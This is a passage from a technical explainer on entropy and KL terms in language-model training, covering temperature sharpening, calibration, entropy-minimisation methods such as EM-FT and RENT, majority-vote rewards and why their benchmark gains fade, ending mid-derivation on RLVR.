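Some developers deliberately train far below the threshold. For example, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used λ = 1 and β = 0.001 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. These formulas describe where training would end if it ran to completion and the network could represent any distribution. Real runs may stop well short of that.

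### Sharpening a calibrated reference

The earlier model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can serve as the reference. Suppose it is calibrated, so its first, second and third choices are right on 60%, 30% and 10% of the questions. The table shows the optimum for six ratios of λ to β.

| λ/β | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
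| First choice | 0.473 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.783 | 0.970 | 1 |
| Second choice | 0.334 | 0.300 | 0.275 | 0.196 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Third choice | 0.193 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.038 | 0.898 | 0.818 | 0.594 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.943 | 0.898 | 0.907 | 1.019 | 1.966 | infinite |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −0.13 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of one random sample | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
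| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.050 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.395 | 0.511 |

At λ/β = 0.5, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. As before, this makes the model overconfident by 18 percentage points.

Even so, the accuracy of a single random sample rises from 0.46 to 0.53. It rises only because the model gives its most probable answer more often, and the model has learned nothing about any question. Sharpening can't raise this accuracy above 0.60, which the original model would reach by always giving its most probable answer. But the chance that at least one of four samples is right falls from 0.85 to 0.78. A benchmark that scores one sample per question would therefore show an improvement even though calibration and log loss have both got worse.

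Sharpening raises sampled accuracy only if right answers tend to be more likely than wrong ones. Tomihari and Sato prove that the rate at which sampled accuracy changes as the exponent increases equals the covariance between correctness and log probability under the sharpened distribution. If the first choice were right on 30% of the questions and the second on 60%, the same sharpening would lower sampled accuracy from 37% to 35%. In their tests on competition mathematics with artificial rewards, the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance.

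A small entropy weight can make a model overconfident with little effect on log loss. At λ/β = 0.2, confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 percentage points, but log loss rises by only 0.009 nats. In this example, log loss is lowest when the model is calibrated, so a small entropy weight barely changes it, while confidence rises roughly in proportion to the weight. A developer who monitors only log loss could miss the early stages of overconfidence.

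In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove that, among all distributions with a given entropy, a tempered version of the reference has the lowest reverse KL from it. In the example, swapping the first two probabilities after sharpening would leave entropy at 0.594 nats but raise reverse KL from 0.091 to 0.50. An entropy term is therefore not an unusually disruptive way to lower entropy, but staying as close as possible to the reference doesn't keep the model calibrated.

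### Sharpening an underconfident reference

If the reference's three choices are instead right on 78.3%, 19.6% and 2.2% of the questions, the reference is underconfident, and the same step (λ/β = 0.5) corrects this exactly. Log loss falls from 0.685 to 0.594 nats, and sampled accuracy rises from 0.53 to 0.65.

The objective, the weights and the change in the model are identical in both cases, and so is the reverse KL, at 0.091 nats. A developer therefore cannot tell from entropy or distance from the reference whether the step helped, and has to compare the model's predictions with the right answers. A ratio above 0.5 would make even this second model overconfident, because nothing in the objective stops sharpening once confidence matches accuracy.

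Base models that reason step by step through easy problems may benefit from this sharpening, but a single ratio applies the same temperature to every question. If a model is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, any ratio that improves calibration on one group will worsen it on the other.

### Adding a reward

With a reward r(y), training minimises the earlier objective minus the average reward. The derivative gains a term of −r(y), and for β greater than λ the optimum becomes

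π*(y) = ref(y)^(β/(β − λ)) exp(r(y)/(β − λ)) / Z

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) obtained an equivalent formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* by giving the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Their entropy weight α corresponds to β − λ here.

When the objective includes a reward, the result depends on the difference between the two weights, β − λ, as well as their ratio. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and no entropy term, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's odds against an unrewarded one by e^25. Setting λ to 0.02 raises that factor to e^50.

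A positive λ sharpens the result of the reward and the anchor together, since the formula is equivalent to

π*(y) ∝ [ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]^(β/(β − λ))

The expression in square brackets is the optimum without an entropy term, before normalisation, so adding an entropy term never changes which output is most probable. Suppose the reference probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second output is correct, and β = 1. If the correct output earns a reward of 1, its probability rises to 0.54 without an entropy term and to 0.64 with λ = 0.5. If the reward is only 0.5, the incorrect first output remains the most probable, and λ = 0.5 lowers the correct output's probability from 0.41 to 0.40.

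When β is at or below λ, the optimal policy puts all the probability on the output with the highest r(y) + β log ref(y). This output can differ from the reference model's most likely one if its reward is high enough.

Juneja and colleagues argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because an optimum of this form gives some probability to every output the reference can produce. The proof is correct for their setting, which has no positive entropy term, but that probability can be extremely small. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which 80% of people prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference. If the reward model fits these preferences, the optimum is proportional to ref(y) p(y)^(1/β), where p(y) is the share of people who prefer response y. At β = 0.1 the favoured response gets 99.9999% of the probability, so the model loses nearly all its variety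 even without a term that lowers entropy.

### Raising entropy with a negative weight

A negative λ makes β − λ larger than β, which raises the temperature above 1 and weakens the reward. *FERPO* (2026) derives the same optimum for this case, in a reinforcement learning method with both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. This case has no collapse threshold, because the objective always favours some spread.

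In the 80% example, setting λ = −0.1 with β = 0.1 reduces the favoured response's probability from 99.9999% to 99.9%. Matching people's preferences would require λ = −0.9, so that β − λ = 1. The entropy weight would then be nine times the size of the KL weight, much larger than the small entropy bonuses common in reinforcement learning.

A negative λ (an entropy bonus) and a larger β (a stronger KL penalty) both limit sharpening, but they move the model toward different distributions. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that, for a single generation step, a very strong entropy bonus brings all tokens close to equal probability, whereas a very strong KL penalty brings the model close to the reference. An entropy bonus can therefore make a calibrated reference underconfident, as in the first column of the table, while a KL penalty would keep it calibrated.

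Slocum and colleagues tested large entropy bonuses on Mistral-7B, using a version of direct preference optimisation with separate entropy and reference weights. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of the option letters in two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. With λ = 0, preference training made calibration worse than in the starting model. Raising β − λ above β reduced the calibration error, eventually below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed similar to the λ = 0 version's. This fits the formula, since the bonus counteracts the overconfidence that preference training created. The tests cover only one model, and response quality declined when the bonus was very large.

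### How far confidence can move

The KL penalty also limits changes in confidence, whatever caused them. Pinsker's inequality says that the probabilities two distributions give to any event differ by at most

sqrt(KL(π || ref) / 2)

Confidence is the probability of the top answer, so it can't change by more than this limit either, even if the top answer changes. In the example with λ/β = 0.5, reverse KL is 0.091 nats and the limit is 0.21, close to the actual change of 0.18. Reverse KL must stay below 0.005 nats to guarantee a change of no more than 0.05.

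This limit applies to each question. Across many questions, the average change in confidence is at most the square root of half the average KL, but the change on a particular question can be much larger. The inequality does not limit how much the top answer's accuracy can change. If two answers have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny shift can swap their order. Confidence would hardly change, but accuracy could change a lot if the reference's probability for either answer was far from how often that answer is correct.

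The calculation requires the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over final answers, which most training runs don't report. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, note that the KL divergence for a complete response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.005 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's limit is then 1.58, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. The limit reaches 1 at 2 nats.

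Using a different inequality hardly helps. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which gives a limit of sqrt(1 − exp(−KL)) and is tighter when the KL is above 1.594 nats. At 5 nats its limit is 0.997, so confidence could still change by almost any amount.

The KL over final answers can never exceed the KL over complete responses, but it can be far smaller, so a large KL over complete responses does not mean that confidence has changed much. Suppose a model learns to begin every response with a phrase that the reference would rarely use, but gives the same final answers with the same probabilities. The KL over complete responses can then be several nats, while the KL over final answers is zero.

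A developer also cannot use the average KL per token in place of the KL per answer. For 0.005 nats per token, Pinsker's formula gives a limit of 0.05, but that limit applies only to the average change in next-token confidence. The whole 5 nats could come from a few tokens that determine the final answer. A developer can check this directly by sampling complete responses from both models and comparing how often each final answer appears.

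### Tempering sequences and tempering tokens

The formula T = 1 − λ/β holds for both complete responses and single tokens, but tempering one gives a different model from tempering the other. Tempering complete responses is the global temperature scaling used by Braverman and colleagues, here with the exponent 1/T. Ordinary temperature applies to single tokens and adjusts each step regardless of what could follow.

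Zhang and colleagues give a small example. A model begins with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5, and then chooses one of two endings. The complete sequences that begin with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and those that begin with B have 0.25 each. At T = 0.5, sequence tempering gives A a probability of

(0.1² + 0.4²) / (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.576

Token tempering leaves A and B at 0.5 each at any temperature, because they are equally likely at that step. Sequence tempering favours A because one of its endings is very likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes this as a preference for tokens with a few very likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) at T = 0.5, answers whose first token has an uncertain continuation get a total probability of 0.213 under sequence tempering and 0.308 under token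 tempering.

Tomihari and Sato calculated the difference exactly. If the exponent is a = 1/T, switching from token to sequence tempering multiplies the odds of A against B by

exp[(1 − a)(H_a(A) − H_a(B))]

Here H_a(A) = log(Σ p(z)^a)/(1 − a) is the Rényi entropy of the possible continuations z of A. In the example, it is 0.39 nats after A and 0.69 after B. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 1.36, which matches the ratio of 0.576 to 0.424. Sequence tempering takes a lot of computation during generation because this factor depends on all possible continuations.

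The token-by-token correction developed by Cao and colleagues is a first-order approximation to sequence tempering, with ordinary entropy in place of Rényi entropy. Training with an entropy term and a KL penalty could in principle make a model's entropy equal its log loss on human text. Raising the reference model's probability for every text to the power 1 + s, then normalizing, requires an entropy weight of λ = βs/(1 + s). The developer would still have to choose s by measuring log loss on human text.

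Two training runs with the same λ and β can approach different kinds of tempering, depending on how the code calculates the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the full gradient of the sequence KL includes each token's effect on the divergence at all later tokens. Tang and Munos note that a popular implementation counts only the divergence at the token itself. If the code treats both the entropy and KL terms this way, each next-token distribution settles separately at temperature T, which is token tempering. With full gradients for both terms, the optimum is sequence tempering.

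The difference between token and sequence tempering can be modest in practice. Tomihari and Sato tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without any further training, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The accuracy of its samples was 0.508 at normal temperature, 0.683 with token tempering at T = 0.25, and 0.714 with an approximation to sequence tempering using the same exponent. That approximation has the same target as an entropy term with λ/β = 0.75. Token tempering achieved most of the gain. As in the three-choice example, sampled accuracy rose considerably without the model learning anything new.

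The same researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own sequence-tempered answers to 500 other problems. Accuracy reached 0.643 with normal sampling and 0.722 with token tempering, so training can do much of the computation that sequence tempering would otherwise require. A randomly initialised network scored zero with and without sequence tempering, because its more probable outputs were not correct more often.

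The results are less favourable for open-ended writing. Zhang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate text from GPT-2. Ratings generally improved as the log probability of the text rose to about −58 nats, then declined because the likeliest passages were often repetitive. Even after Zhang and colleagues excluded passages above that point, a sampler based on sequence tempering performed poorly against standard token-by-token methods. Tomihari and Sato's covariance result explains the decline, since more sharpening lowers quality once likelier text is no longer better.

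Above T = 1, sequence tempering has a clearer advantage. It preserves the likelihood ranking of complete responses, whereas token tempering can change that ranking and makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step. Slocum and colleagues found that a preference-trained model sampled at a token temperature of 1.4 sometimes produced strings of non-words. A model trained toward a sequence temperature of 2 was similarly varied but made far fewer such errors. On hard grade-school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, models trained toward a sequence temperature above 1 solved 10% more than standard preference training and 4% more than token tempering. On easy and medium problems, standard preference training did best.

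## Training a model to lower its own entropy

Entropy minimisation trains a model on little more than the λ term from the previous section. The model answers questions, and training makes it more confident in its answers without checking whether they are right, so a developer needs questions but no answer key. This raises some models' benchmark scores almost as much as training on correct answers does, but it helps other models little or lowers their scores.

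### Entropy as a loss and as a reward

Agarwal and colleagues tested two ways of training a model and one way of adjusting its outputs during generation. Their fine-tuning version, EM-FT, samples a response to each prompt and lowers the sum of its token entropies:

loss = H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T

H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at step t. The method is like supervised fine-tuning, except that the model generates its own training text and training minimizes entropy instead of log loss.

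The reinforcement learning version, EM-RL, gives each sampled response a reward and makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The researchers tried two rewards:

sequence reward = log p(response)

token reward = −(H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T)

Both rewards average to minus the trajectory entropy, and the token reward is less noisy, but they train the model differently. A model can lower its trajectory entropy by sharpening each next-token distribution or by choosing tokens whose continuations are more predictable. EM-FT only sharpens the distributions, because its gradient leaves out how each token affects the entropies that follow. The token reward only trains the model to choose tokens with more predictable continuations, while the sequence reward trains it to do both.

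Suppose a model begins a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, two endings are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After B, two endings are possible, with probabilities of 0.5 each. EM-FT sharpens the distribution over endings after A but doesn't change the split between A and B, because the gradient of entropy is zero at an even split. The token reward is −1.19 for any response that begins with A and −1.39 for any that begins with B, so training on it makes A more likely without favouring one ending over the other. In a real network these effects mix, because every distribution depends on the same weights.

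Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming prompts. EM-RL sampled four responses to each prompt and compared each response's reward with those of the other three. EM-FT sampled one, so it needed about a thirteenth of the computation. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For comparison, it includes GRPO and the similar RLOO, two algorithms that used correct answers.

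| | Uses correct answers | Mathematics (five tests) | Programming (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, sequence reward | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL, token reward | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

On MATH500, the token reward raised accuracy from 43.8% to 70.8%, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. On AIME 2024, a harder contest, the token reward raised accuracy from 15.6% to 18.9%, while EM-FT lowered it to 14.4%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points.

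The reverse KL penalty, with β = 0.001, was far too weak to keep the model from settling on a single response to each prompt, and the researchers say it has no effect on entropy minimisation. They instead stopped each reinforcement learning run early, based on its results on a validation set. A developer who picks the stopping point by accuracy still needs some labelled problems.

The third method, EM-INF, leaves the weights unchanged. At each step of generation it treats the scores for the next token as adjustable numbers and takes 5 to 15 gradient steps to reduce

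loss = max(H, δ)

where H is the entropy of the resulting distribution. The floor δ, between 0.1 and 0.5, stops the adjustment before the model always picks its top token. Each gradient step changes the score of token v in proportion to p(v)(log p(v) + H). The scores of likely tokens rise. Tokens of middling probability fall the most, while very rare tokens barely move because p(v) is so small. A middling token can therefore drop below a rarer one, which never happens when temperature changes, although the top token keeps its place.

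EM-INF raised the average mathematics score of three instruction-tuned models by 1.5 to 2.2 points. A simpler method, which lowers the temperature at each step until entropy reaches a target, did better on two of the three. EM-INF's reordering may matter more on hard problems. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 4.6% of the main problems without either method, 7.6% with the adjusted temperature and 10.7% with EM-INF.

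### Rewarding average confidence

A sum of token entropies penalises long responses, since every extra token adds to it. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, avoided this by dividing by the number of tokens. Their method, RENT, uses GRPO with the reward

reward = −(H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T) / T

The researchers also compared the model's confidence in different parts of a response with the response's accuracy. The correlation was strongest for the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, and weak for the early ones. The model can begin the same solution in many ways, so the entropy of early tokens does little to predict whether the solution will be right. Like a high AUROC, the correlation doesn't mean that the probabilities of final-answer tokens are calibrated.

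RENT raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 3 to 8 points on each of six instruction-tuned models. The largest single gain was on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct went from 22.5% to 40%. Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Mathematics benchmarks often require the final answer in a box, and the grading program marks a right answer wrong if the box is missing. When Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded only the correct format, the average gain was between a third and two thirds of RENT's, depending on the model.

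The model also trained on the test questions, without their answers, on every benchmark except GSM8K. This is a legitimate use of the method, since a developer may want to adapt a model to a particular set of unanswered questions, but the results give little evidence of how much a model would improve on new questions. On GSM8K, which had separate training questions, five of the six models gained about one point or less, and Mistral-7B-Instruct gained 11.

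### Training on a single prompt

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on only one problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. They minimised the average token entropy of the model's own responses for ten steps, with 64 responses per step and a sampling temperature of 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six tests of mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. Training the same way on a larger set of prompts raised the average to only 43.0%.

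These figures are peak scores from an unstable procedure. With identical settings, average scores differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds. The researchers chose a temperature of 0.5 partly because its results varied more and so reached higher peaks. A typical run would therefore score lower. The training didn't use correct answers, but the researchers used them to select the prompt, looking for a problem that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others.

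Other models gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B improved by about one point, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly changed. SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, lost about five points. Gao and colleagues concluded that entropy minimisation reshapes a model's distribution and does not teach the model anything new. This fits the earlier calculation, in which sharpening raised the accuracy of a random sample without changing which answer was most probable.

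Lower temperature alone may explain much of the gain. When Tomihari and Sato sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.25 without further training, its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.3%, close to the 67.2% that Agarwal and colleagues obtained with EM-FT. The two studies used different set-ups, so the comparison is only approximate. A fair test of entropy minimisation would compare the trained model with the starting model at its best temperature.

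Another possible explanation is contamination. If Qwen's pretraining data included test problems and their solutions, sharpening could make the model repeat solutions it had memorised. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026) tested this by pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that excluded the test material. Training this model on one unlabelled example for about ten steps again improved its performance substantially in mathematics, logic and programming. The effect therefore does not require memorised test answers, though they may have enlarged it in Qwen models.

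### Lowering entropy over meanings

Token entropy falls when a model settles on one wording, even if its answers are as divided as before. EMPO avoids this by rewarding agreement between answers. As He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, set out, it samples G responses to a question, groups them by meaning and gives each response the reward

reward = (number of responses in its group) / G

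In the earlier example, a model answered "Canberra" or "It's Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. With many samples, either wording of the right answer receives a reward of 0.6, and "Sydney" receives 0.4. The average reward is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, and it reaches 1 only when every response has the same meaning. The negative logarithm of this average is a Rényi entropy over meanings, so raising the reward lowers that entropy without requiring the model to vary its wording less.

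Agarwal and colleagues tried the same reward on mathematics, where two responses count as having the same meaning if their final answers match. It raised the model's average score on five tests from 24.9% to 40.7%, slightly less than the token reward did. They couldn't use it for programming, because matching final answers doesn't show whether two programs have the same meaning.

Majority voting is similar to EMPO but cruder. It gives a reward of 1 to every response with the most common answer and 0 to the rest, as if the most common answer were known to be correct. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Prabhudesai and colleagues obtained an average of 55.9% with majority voting and 57.7% with RENT. Most of the difference came from AIME.

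### Confidence has to track correctness already

All these methods make likely answers more likely, so they raise accuracy only on questions where the likely answers tend to be right. Majority voting between two possible answers is the simplest example. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the model's most common answer is wrong whenever a single response is right less than half the time. Sampling more responses then makes the majority less accurate. If each response has a 0.4 probability of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time with three responses and 27% with nine. If the probability is 0.6, the figures are 65% and 73%.

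With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. This often happens in mathematics, where errors lead to many different numbers. This outcome is less likely when a misconception leads to one particular wrong answer.

Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from entropy minimisation on a task about personal values. The model received several statements about a person's preferences and had to predict whether the same person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after three kinds of entropy minimisation. They suggest that the model's confidence reflects values common in the pretraining data, which are a poor guide to one individual.

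Llama models have also gained less than Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 19.6% on the five mathematics tests used by Agarwal and colleagues, and between 19.9% and 20.5% after entropy minimisation. Training with RLOO and correct answers raised the average to 25.6%, so the model could learn from these problems, but training on its own confidence barely helped. Prabhudesai and colleagues report larger gains for the same model, including an improvement from 22% to 34% on one contest, but for that result they trained the model on the test questions.

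*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on three models under the same conditions, with 7,500 training problems and nine benchmarks. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| | Before training | Entropy reward | Majority voting | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 43.9 |
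| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 |

On the two Qwen models, the entropy reward produced about 80% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On Llama it produced no gain, although majority voting still worked. Agreement between final answers was evidently a better sign of correctness there than confidence in individual tokens. The comparison is biased toward the methods without labels, because Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint from any run that later collapsed.

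One proposed explanation is that training determines whether a model becomes more correct as it becomes more certain. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) stopped models at several points in their reasoning and estimated the distribution of the final answer at each point. They calculated the correlation between the entropy of that distribution and the surprisal (negative log probability) of the right answer. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain.

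On GSM8K the correlation was 0.68 for the base model Qwen2.5-3B, −0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.30 for Gemma-2-9B. Instruction tuning raised it to 0.76 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. On algebra problems from the harder MATH dataset, most of the base models had negative correlations, including Qwen2.5-3B at −0.10.

This helps explain why Qwen base models respond well, but not why Agarwal and colleagues got a weak result. They used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which had a positive correlation even on the harder problems (0.49, compared with −0.54 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). The measure follows certainty within one response, whereas training with an entropy reward compares several responses to the same question, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A developer can test the condition more directly by checking, on a small labelled set, whether the more confident of two responses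 to a question is usually the better one.

### Why the gains fade

Longer training often undoes the improvement. Gao and colleagues saw scores peak at about step 10 and then decline, while entropy kept falling. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found a similar pattern with larger training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems, with eight responses per problem and β = 0.005. Their three rewards were the negative of the average token entropy, the average log probability of the sampled tokens, and self-certainty, which is the average of KL(uniform || model) over the response.

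Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level. Some runs broke down completely, with responses suddenly becoming very short. Qwen2.5-Math, which had much more mathematical training, kept improving. The researchers counted right answers by Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 separately from correctly formatted ones:

| | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
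| Right answer in the right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer in the wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

(The paper prints 235 as the last total, but by its own counts that is the number of wrong answers.) The benchmark score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 steps. The whole gain came from formatting, since the model solved two fewer problems than before. In the next 20 steps, formatting could not raise the score any further, and the model gave 28 fewer right answers.

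Zhang and colleagues link the decline to words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a more detailed argument. The next token is usually uncertain there, so lowering entropy makes these words rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. The researchers argue that this helps at first, because the model finishes its answer within the length limit, but later hurts, because the model sticks with its first approach. They didn't vary the frequency of these words independently, so their argument relies on the timing of the changes.

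Zhang and colleagues also blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved, while those at 0.436 or less gained little or nothing. They conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. But base models are also worse at following format instructions, and blending changes this ability along with entropy.

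He and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with every internal reward they tested. Different settings only changed when a model collapsed, and the timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness. They propose using the number of steps before collapse as a test, since it predicts how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers and takes less compute to measure than a full run.

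Training on majority-vote labels appears to collapse mainly because it reinforces wrong answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared GRPO with correct labels, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. Performance with the unfiltered majority-vote labels improved and then deteriorated rapidly. The labels had been getting less accurate before the drop, because each round of training made wrong answers more common in the next vote. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable, but developers can't do this without the correct answers.

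Collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. found that models trained on small datasets did not collapse, even when the model's preferred answer to every problem was wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the difference to shared weights. An update on one problem also changes the answers to others, and with enough problems these effects add up in a common direction. Removing that common direction eliminated collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Ye et al. saw the end result of this process under majority voting, when a model gave the same final answer to entire batches of different questions.

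In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models with higher starting entropy were more likely to collapse, and models that started out confident never collapsed. The base models that gain most from entropy minimisation may therefore also be the most likely to collapse.

### Raising entropy can lift scores too

Raising entropy can also raise scores, which suggests that low entropy is not the reason for the early gains. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) studied GRPO on a single problem, the same one about wind and sails that Gao and colleagues later used. When the researchers removed the correctness reward and kept only the entropy term, with λ = −0.001 to raise entropy, scores rose for a few steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the average over six mathematics tests, in per cent.

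| | Steps | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 36.0 | 63.4 | 17.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 51.0 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 17.5 | 19.5 |

Tianle Wang reproduced the result on the smallest model using the original code, and its MATH500 accuracy rose from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 steps. The improvement was larger with deterministic generation than at a temperature of 0.6, so it did not depend on random sampling during the test. In the original study, training with only a KL penalty and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) left accuracy at 39.0%, so the entropy term was responsible for the improvement. However, the improvement doesn't last. Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to raise entropy eventually makes the model collapse.

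A change that occurs whether entropy rises or falls can't be due to the direction in which entropy moves. The most likely common cause is that the starting model often fails to give an answer. In one example from the single-problem study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B copied the question and then repeated the word "Highlight" without reaching an answer. A model stuck in a loop like this has very low token entropy, so raising entropy could break the loop. Lowering entropy could also produce more answers if the model's more confident responses are the ones that end with a properly boxed answer.

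The single-problem study also attributes a large part of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning to formatting. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards, it averaged 52.8% over five benchmarks, the same as with a reward for format alone. RENT reached 57.7%, so its reward helped more than either control.

Lowering entropy also led to higher accuracy than raising it on the larger Qwen model. From similar starting points and with the same training problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 78.8% on MATH500 when Gao and colleagues trained it to lower its entropy, but only 57.2% when training raised entropy. The first figure is a peak over many runs, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that formatting explains only part of the improvement and that sharpening explains much of the rest. To separate the two effects, a developer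 can train a copy of the model with a reward for format alone and use that copy as the baseline instead of the starting model.

### Calibration after entropy minimisation

Researchers have measured accuracy after entropy minimisation and majority-vote training far more often than calibration. The main results of the experiments above are accuracies and don't include expected calibration error before and after training. Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimisation might be a lightweight way to calibrate a model, but they leave testing this to future work.

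Some papers use calibration terms to describe other observations. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues describe the late decline as overconfidence, which they infer from falling accuracy, falling entropy and changes in the text, without comparing confidence with accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues show that confidence and accuracy rise together during training, which can happen whether calibration improves or worsens. For example, if accuracy rose from 76% to 82% while average confidence rose from 80% to 97%, the gap between them would grow from 4 to 15 percentage points.

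Accuracy gives a rough prediction of the ECE. If training continues until the model always gives the same answer to a question, its confidence measured from repeated samples is 1, so the ECE is 1 minus accuracy. At the 70.8% accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues reached on MATH500, the ECE would be about 0.29. Stopping training earlier should give a lower ECE. In the extreme case seen by Ye and colleagues, where a model gives one answer to many different questions, the ECE would be close to 1.

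The decline in accuracy should worsen calibration for any model already overconfident. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B answered 28 fewer questions correctly at step 40 than at step 20, out of about 500. Unless its average confidence also fell, which is unlikely while training is lowering entropy, the gap between its confidence and accuracy moved at least 5 points toward overconfidence.

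Early in training, calibration could improve for base models that reason step by step on easy problems, since these models tend to start out underconfident. But if an evaluator counts every unboxed answer as wrong, a model that learns to box its answers will appear less overconfident even though its confidence in them hasn't changed. An evaluator can avoid this by extracting answers in any format and reporting formatting errors separately.

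## Choosing the entropy term in training with a correctness reward

When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, training can raise a model's accuracy without using its confidence as a guide. Entropy usually falls anyway, often to near zero within a few hundred steps. Developers who use RLVR therefore rarely want a positive entropy weight λ. They have to decide whether and how strongly to resist the fall, with a negative λ (an entropy bonus) or by changing the algorithm.

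### Why entropy falls without an entropy term

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the checker gives a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the others. The average reward is 0.6, so the first answer has an advantage of 0.4 and the others have −0.6 each. (GRPO would also divide these by their standard deviation, which here changes only the size of the step.) Averaged over many samples, one training step changes the score of answer a by

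change in score = η π(a) A(a)

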